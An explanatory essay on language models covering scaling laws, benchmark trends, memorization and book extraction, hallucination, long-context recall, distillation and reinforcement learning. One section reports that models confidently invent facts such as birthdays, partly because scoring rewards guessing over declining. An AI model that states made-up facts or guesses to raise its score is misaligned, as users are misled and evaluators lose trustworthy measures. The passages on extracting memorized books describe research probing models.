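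Suppose a developer wants the loss of 1.973 from the table, but with 30 billion parameters instead of 74 billion. According to the refitted formula, the smaller model needs 5.2 trillion training tokens, or about 170 per parameter, and training it takes 55% more compute. It then uses 59% less compute for each token it processes, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 3.7 trillion tokens of use. A service with 100 million daily users, each using a thousand tokens a day, would reach that total in under six weeks.

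Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a smaller model is cheaper to run and needs less memory. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. The savings grow when models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, because each answer then uses more tokens.

Training on more text can only partly make up for a smaller model. Even with unlimited text, the formula predicts a loss of 1.927 for a 30-billion-parameter model, which is still higher than the loss of the 240-billion-parameter model in the table. Long training also uses up text quickly, and developers increasingly repeat or rewrite the text they have.

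### Why the curves might be power laws

Nobody has settled why loss follows this pattern. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the question open and investigates it by splitting the loss into components and checking which shrink as models grow.

One theory, associated with the physicist Eric Michaud, treats a model's knowledge as many separate skills and facts, a few needed constantly and most needed rarely. The model learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s). If a model has room for n skills, its remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones, and their sum follows a power law, roughly proportional to 1/n^s. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, s is the exponent α.

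This theory explains how thousands of abrupt gains could add up to a smooth curve, but its simplest version does not fit the measurements well. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the data exponent, β, should equal s/(1+s). An s of 0.35 gives a β of 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02.

A geometric theory treats training examples as points in a space and a model as a way of filling in the gaps between them. With D examples in a space of d dimensions, the typical gap is proportional to 1/D^(1/d). If the error depends on some power of the gap, loss also falls as a power of D. Loss falls more slowly in spaces with more dimensions, because filling them takes far more points. The theory is hard to apply to human language because its number of dimensions is hard to measure.

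The two theories differ on what could change the shape of the curve. If the obstacle is rare skills, better-chosen text might help a great deal, because a developer could show the model more examples of them. Neither theory guarantees that the curve will continue, and for now the main reason to expect it to is how well it has held so far.

### From lower loss to new abilities

Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. A tenfold increase in compute that lowers the loss from 1.973 to 1.921 reduces the model's average uncertainty only slightly, from a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens to one among 6.8. The refitted formula gives similarly close losses for Gopher (2.000) and Chinchilla (1.974), but on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

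Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven. It did better in 51 of the subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it raised the average from 54.4% to 65.1% but did worse on four of the 62 tasks, and the loss curve did not indicate which four.

A model can improve greatly at one skill with little change in its loss, partly because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, and learning the skill cuts the loss on that token from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only about 0.00005, too little to notice on a chart, but the model could go from failing a test of that skill to passing it.

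Scoring rules can also turn steady progress into a jump. Imagine a task with 50 steps, all of which have to be right, and a model whose error rate per step keeps halving:

| Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 73% |

When a test gives credit only for the final answer to a multi-step task, a model's score can stay flat and then jump even though the model has been improving throughout. Giving credit for each correct step would show that improvement. A jump in the score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A flat score is also weak evidence that scaling has stopped working, because the model may be getting more steps right without reaching the final answer, or may still be improving after it has answered every question correctly.

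### The recent record

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids some of these problems by measuring a task's length as the time skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

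The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for them. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the longest horizons are also uncertain because few of the test tasks are that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

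Work inside companies looks harder for models than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released for their own research tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This casts doubt on the idea that a model could do any 27-hour job. It is weaker evidence against the trend, since a measure can overstate the level and still track improvement.

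ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore, work out the goal and plan in unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

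On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the best score was 8% in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools and the earlier models could not, so part of the gain may come from looking things up or running calculations.

### How much of this comes from larger pre-training?

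ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in several ways, so the results show unusually clearly how reasoning effort affects a single model's score. On the standard setup, the model scored 38.6% with medium effort and 62.7% with the maximum. The weights were identical, so pre-training cannot account for the difference. The whole test also cost less at the higher effort, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model solved the games in fewer moves.

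Memory had an even larger effect. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 98% and 100% at medium effort and above. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

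A much smaller system can also do well with careful engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open 176-billion-parameter model, compressed to run on one graphics processor, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition. The program kept files of rules it had confirmed and ideas it had ruled out. Frieder credits the result to many design, inference and training choices, including some reinforcement learning.

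Post-training also explains some of the gains. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. METR's results fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If larger pre-training were the main cause, these abilities would probably have improved more evenly.

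Pre-training still matters. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from under 1% to 81.2%, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal. But the gains could have come from pre-training, post-training or better algorithms for either, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because companies rarely publish how much compute they used at each stage. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute, so the record still supports the broad claim that more compute makes models more capable. It gives much less support to forecasts that extrapolate future abilities from the pre-training curve.

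## How much of what it reads does a model remember?

A model's weights hold only part of its training text. Some models can recite a few books almost whole but can produce hardly a sentence of most others. The weights can be copied exactly, so every copy of a model holds whatever the original held. The context window keeps every token exactly, but models use some of those tokens much better than others.

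### Measuring capacity with random data

A correct answer does not show whether a model has stored it. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" may remember the line or know how to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues removed this ambiguity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small models on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it.

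The team drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one takes 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048, so a sequence of 64 tokens contains 704 bits. The better a trained model predicts the true token, the fewer of those bits are still missing:

bits stored for a token = 11 + log₂ P(true token)

A model that has learned nothing gives the true token a probability of 1/2,048, so the formula gives zero bits. At a probability of 0.5 the model has stored 10 of the 11 bits, and at a probability of 1 it has stored all 11. The total is the sum of these bits over the whole data set.

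The models stored small data sets completely. As the sets grew, the amount they stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored per parameter only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

The number of bits a neural network stores per parameter varies, and experiments with other training data have given different figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, using invented facts. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.8 in two-layer models that had to learn a random label for each pair of numbers. Each label held only about 7 bits, and the models had to tell thousands of similar inputs apart to retrieve it, which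 may explain some of the difference. The design of the models and the training may also have contributed.

Filling a model's capacity also takes many passes over the data. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion sequences, counting repeats. Even with a set of eight million, that meant about 250 passes, which were not enough to reach the ceiling. In Song and Ye's experiments, filling half of a model's capacity took about 85 times as many passes as filling a tenth. Pre-training usually covers most of its text only once or a few times, so it may leave a model well short of its ceiling.

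### A trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The raw text of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes. That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because much of any text is predictable and need not be stored. A common rough figure for the unpredictable part of English is one bit per character, which brings the text down to 7.5 terabytes. (The losses of about 1.9 per token in the previous section come to roughly 0.7 bits per character.)

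| Bits per parameter | Material stored | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Share of raw text | Share at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Random tokens | 450 GB | 0.75% | 6% |
| 2 | Invented facts | 250 GB | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | Random labels | 100 GB | 0.17% | 1.3% |

This is a very long extrapolation. The largest models in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters, and a trillion is 50,000 times that. The team also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used them to test a different prediction, about whether an outsider can tell that a passage was in the training data.

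Even the highest figure leaves room for only a small part of the text, and the same weights also have to hold grammar, arithmetic and every other skill. Still, at one bit per character, 450 gigabytes would hold about 13 million books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. That capacity is 3,600 times the estimate of human long-term memory that Bostrom quoted, a billion bits, so a model can lose nearly all of its training text and still retain far more than a person.

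Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. The models memorized small sets almost word for word. Once a set exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model that cannot store every passage has to reuse what passages have in common. Models trained on the largest sets completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general skill at prediction.

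Running out of room to memorize cannot be the only reason models learn general rules. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some models had plenty of room to memorize the examples but learned the rule straight away, apparently because that was quicker than memorizing.

### Judging a model's size by what it knows

If obscure facts take up space in a model, one that knows more of them probably has more parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this idea to build a test that estimates the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The test has 1,400 questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on, grouped into seven levels of obscurity. Li first gave it to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.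 Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

The 90% range for these estimates extends about threefold in either direction, so a model estimated to have a trillion parameters could have anywhere from 300 billion to 3 trillion. The test underestimates the size of models that refuse some questions. To remove ambiguous questions, Li also dropped those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, but this favours the trend the test was built to measure.

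Small models have improved quickly on standard tests, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. But across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no such improvement on obscure facts after accounting for model size. Better training can teach a method more compactly, but not a fact such as the year a student contest began, which no model can work out from other knowledge. Li cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

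### Which books models can recite

Average figures hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because to reach it a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average across the 50 tokens.

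The team checked the method on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of these books, a novel, the most likely passage had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Chance therefore cannot explain the passages the test counts as memorized.

Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, had memorized the most, about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books that the study drew on. But it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced nearly the whole book. It had memorized under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel, at a slightly stricter threshold.

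How much a model recalls also depends on how much of the text it is given. Llama 3.1 70B could continue about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800. Results from short prompts are therefore a minimum for what a model remembers, and a failure to recite a passage is weak evidence that the weights hold no trace of it.

In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, reported results for four commercial models. They tried thirteen books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them well, and added a novel from July 2025 as a control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *1984*, *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby* and the first Harry Potter. For the Harry Potter novel, the best results were:

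| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they remember, because the team used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 declined to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% is weak evidence of how much its weights hold. Most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and the team recovered none of the control novel.

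### Why repetition decides what stays

Each time training reaches a passage, it adjusts the weights to make that passage slightly more likely. Later text moves many of the same weights in other directions, which can largely undo the adjustment for a passage that appears only once. When a line recurs in reviews, fan sites and collections of quotations, training repeats the adjustment each time.

The books show this effect clearly. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could continue only the famous quotations in the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that are popular online.

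Popularity explains only part of what a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size had memorized only 4% and 6%. Developers choose which sources to include, how thoroughly to remove duplicates and how often to repeat a text. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers do not fully understand why a model memorizes one passage and not another.

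Facts are easier for a model to remember than exact wording, because it can learn the same fact from many different sentences. Thousands of pages name the capital of France in different ways, while a little-known scientist's birthday may appear on one page or none.

### How gaps turn into confident errors

A person who has forgotten a date usually knows they have forgotten it, but a language model often gives a date anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

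Pre-training encourages false statements even when every statement in the training text is true. The pattern "was born on", followed by a date, appears millions of times in the text, so the model learns it well. If a particular person's birthday never appears, the model keeps its loss lowest by spreading its probability over all the dates. When the program then picks a token at random, it produces a specific date that is almost certainly wrong.

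Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general bound by comparing two tasks: producing true statements, and telling true statements from false ones. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half drawn evenly from the possible errors. Use the language model as a judge that accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The bound is then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

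V is the number of valid statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies among the statements it accepts, and pre-training tends to make δ small.

An unseen birthday has one valid date and 364 possible errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the set and wrong about the true half, so its error rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

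The share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training text is a rough guide to how often a model will get facts of that kind wrong. The reasoning comes from a statistical method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of a naturalist's butterfly sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They also found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly, or about answers that follow a rule, as in arithmetic.

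The bound applies to models straight after pre-training. Post-training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 invents far fewer facts, though it still invents some. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors largely on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

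They develop a remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. A test can deduct L points for each error and tell the model so. A guess with a probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If it loses three points, the model should be more than 75% sure. Scoring can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the questions stated a reward for declining, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

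This remedy relies on models estimating how likely they are to be right and acting on that estimate. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity partly predicts whether its answer is correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in open models, suggests by its title that a model can decline many questions without following the threshold it was given. Better scoring also replaces a false birthday with "I don't know" without filling the gap in the model's memory.

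### The context window

A model can use text in its context window without having memorized it in training. A window of a million tokens holds about fifteen books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, word for word, even if they were published yesterday. Each time the model writes a new token, it scores the earlier ones for relevance and draws most heavily on those with high scores. A longer window contains more passages that resemble the right one, which makes it harder to pick out.

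Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models in *LEAPS*. Leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at finding a stated fact in 512,000 tokens, but did much worse when they had to combine information from the whole text. In one task, balls sit under cups, the text describes a long series of swaps, and the model has to give the final positions. On this and two similar tasks, leading models often did no better than a crude guessing strategy. Some models' scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80% when the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

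Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code. A short program could follow the cups perfectly, so the result overstates the difficulty for a model that can run code. The result is more worrying for tasks that are hard to program, such as learning a client's preferences from years of correspondence. Most models stopped improving or got worse as they were given more examples, even though more examples should make that kind of learning easier.

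Recall gets harder when the text contains close matches. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a model has to pick out one of eight nearly identical items. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85% over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 50% over lengths up to a million. GPT-5.2 fell from 88% to 47%, but its score for learning from examples in the text stayed at 98%. Across all the tests in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% of its score at the longer range, while the average loss for 26 models was 24%. Some of the losses occurred because the test cut out the middle of texts that were too long for a model's window.

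*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) similarly reports that leading models did well on the basic versions of long-text tasks but failed as the tasks became harder. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points as the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most also became more likely to make up answers about things the documents never mentioned. For Llama 3.3 70B, that rate rose from 42% to 54%.

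### Search, saved notes and added memory

Developers can keep information outside the weights and the context window, and bring in only what a task needs. A search tool does this with web pages or a company's files. It helps most with facts the model remembers poorly. Li cites earlier research in which looking up less popular facts worked but relying on the model's memory did not. The stored text remains exact, and anyone can correct it without retraining the model.

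Saved notes do the same for a model's own work. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that what a model carries forward can greatly affect its performance, and that saving the wrong things can hurt it. Neither notes nor search changes the weights, so one copy of a model can use what another has saved only if someone gives it access.

Some researchers build the outside store into the model. *MSA* (2026) describes a design that selects the relevant parts of a very large memory and processes only those. Its score for answering questions fell by 8.8% as the memory grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million, roughly what a person would read in seven years at two hours a day. The score of an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model used for comparison had collapsed by 512,000 tokens. The questions mainly required finding the right passage, so the result does not show that the design can keep track of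 changes across all that text.

A search also cannot find information that nobody has published, such as someone's birthday, however much text is stored. Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that even a model with web access needs to be able to decline to answer.

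## Can a model surpass the people and models it learned from?

A model learns either from text that people wrote or from the outputs of another model. If training only passed on what those sources already had, a model might know more than any one of them but would never do anything better than the best of them. Learning from another model is easier to study because researchers can give the teacher and the student the same test.

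### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. They wanted small models that were cheap enough to serve many users but performed like large ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the teacher an example, such as a photograph, and record its score for every possible answer.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities, using a setting called the temperature to flatten them.
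3. Show the student the same example, compute its probabilities at the same temperature, and penalize it for differing from the teacher.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the penalty, and move on to the next example.

The temperature, T, enters the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities:

P(answer i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Here zᵢ is the score for answer i. At a temperature of 1 this is the ordinary formula, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but even less likely to mistake for a carrot. With invented scores, the probabilities might be:

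| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.9% | 76.5% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.09% | 18.9% |
| Carrot | −4 | 0.00008% | 4.7% |

A label written by a person only identifies the object as a BMW. The teacher's list of probabilities also shows that a BMW looks far more like a truck than like a carrot. The student would hardly benefit from this at a temperature of 1, because probabilities so close to zero have almost no effect on the penalty, but at a temperature of 5 they have a considerable effect. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

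If the correct answers are known, the student can learn from them as well:

total penalty = w × T² × (penalty against the teacher's list, at temperature T) + (1 − w) × (penalty on the correct answer, at temperature 1)

The penalty against the teacher's list is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the adjustments to the weights by about the same factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when w was well above a half, so that the teacher's list counted for more than the correct answer.

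The same method works for text, with the possible next tokens as the answers. The student learns from one sentence what it would otherwise need many sentences to learn.

### What students learned in the early experiments

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

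The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned something about 3s, because the teacher's lists showed which 2s and 8s looked a little like a 3. It got 877 of the 1,010 test 3s right. Most of its mistakes came from scoring "3" too low on images in general. After the researchers corrected for that with a single number, it got 98.6% of the test 3s right.

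A student model can also outperform each of its teachers individually. In one experiment, ten speech-recognition models differed only in their random starting weights. One model of this design classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, and the average of all ten models' predictions got 61.1%. A single student of the same size got 60.8% after training on that average, in which the teachers' individual mistakes partly cancelled out. The benefit to users was small, since the share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 10.9% to 10.7%.

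### When a teacher is worth its cost

A teacher has to process all the text that the student learns from, and somebody has to train the teacher first. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, adds up the bill. With the costs of 2 FLOP per parameter for reading a token and 6 for training on it, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 80 billion parameters and learned from 1.6 trillion tokens. Running the teacher over the student's text takes 3.3 times as much computing power as training the student, and training the teacher takes 16 times as much. Together, all three steps take about 20 times as much computing power as training the student alone.

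Busbridge and colleagues fitted a scaling law that predicts a student model's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on and its teacher's loss. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. If a developer has no teacher and needs only one student, training the small model directly is generally better. A better teacher does not always produce a better student, since a small model may be unable to imitate a much stronger one.

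### Learning from a teacher's written answers

Many developers now skip the probabilities and train the student on text that the teacher has written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The company trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 72.6% for a student with 32 billion parameters. The same small model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without a teacher.

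This kind of distillation needs only the teacher's answers, so a company can learn from a rival's model without having its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and they don't establish how much the rivals' models improved as a result.

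A student model sometimes outperforms a single teacher model that rewrote its training text, as a later section explains. Most distillation, though, aims to match the teacher's ability, and developers have to produce the first good teacher some other way.

### Why imitation might have a ceiling

Pre-training rewards a model for matching what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose that 60% of the web pages that answer a certain question get it right and 40% make the same error. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67. A more accurate model that gives the right answer 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.85, so training would push it to become less accurate. A perfect predictor of human text, run in the ordinary way, would reproduce human errors.

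A model that only imitates text can still write better than the average writer, because it bases its predictions on all the preceding text. After three careful pages by a specialist, it should predict a fourth of the same quality. But imitation alone would limit the model to roughly the level of the best writer the context leads it to imitate.

### Combining many sources

Mistakes tend to vary more than right answers do. If three judges each decide a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

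0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time. The gain depends on the judges making independent errors, but the errors of several models, or of several copies of one model, are often correlated. The judges must also be better than chance. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

A language model learns from many people, and a developer can take a kind of vote among them by lowering the temperature below 1 when the model runs. If 40% of weak players find the good move in a chess position and the rest split evenly among three blunders, a model that imitates them exactly plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, it plays that move 84% of the time. If the other 60% all made the same blunder, the same setting would reduce the good move's share from 40% to 16%.

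In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved mathematically that a model can outperform its sources when sampled at a low temperature. They also tested this with models trained only on records of chess games. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played better at low temperatures than anyone in their training data, but a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker players' more varied errors, which left more to cancel out.

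The experiment disproves the simplest version of the ceiling, since these models learned only from players weaker than they became. It supports only a modest claim about how far a model can improve this way, because voting recovers the best moves that a group already makes some of the time and cannot supply a move that hardly any of them would consider.

### Joining what no one person knows

A model can also bring together knowledge that no single person has. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, and that a separate group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups barely cited each other, so only someone who knew both subjects was likely to see the connection. From this published evidence, Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported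 the idea.

A language model has read about both subjects in almost any pair, but learning to predict text doesn't alone make it use them together. If researchers studying Raynaud's syndrome had never heard of the work on fish oil, a good imitation of their next paper wouldn't mention it. The model needs a question that calls for both subjects, or training that rewards finding the link.

### When predicting is harder than writing

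The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more radical objection in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. He imagines a list on the web that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by starting with 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that has seen only "8633" has to work out its prime factors, which is far harder than multiplication when the numbers are large. Similarly, the author of a scientific paper can copy a measurement from an instrument, while the model has to predict the result of the experiment.

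So the training task has no ceiling at human ability, but a model doesn't necessarily learn to do the harder parts. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit product with computation that would take a single processor core about 2,700 years, or more than 10^20 cycles. A model with a trillion parameters performs about 2 × 10^12 operations before it writes its next token, so no adjustment of its weights would let it use the team's method within that limit. Many easier cases are within reach, but lists of products and their factors are so rare in the training text that learning to factor would barely lower the loss.

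People are in a similar position. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a human brain predicts the next piece of sensory data. Predicting that data perfectly would require knowing what everyone in the room was about to say, and brains have not learned to do that. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes a supposed barrier but doesn't show how far past it a model can get through ordinary pre-training.

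### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards drops the aim of matching human text. The model attempts a problem many times, and software checks each result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running a program against tests. Training then changes the weights according to

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × slope of the attempt's log-probability

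If two of 16 attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 point and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.125. Training gives each successful attempt a weight of 0.875, which makes every token in it more likely, and each failed attempt a weight of −0.125, which makes its tokens slightly less likely. Nobody has to write a solution, and a successful approach that no person would have tried earns the same point as a familiar one.

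DeepSeek demonstrated this early with R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pre-training to this kind of training, with no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000 attempts. More compute helps by allowing more attempts, but the model must start with some chance of success, which in practice it gets from imitating people.

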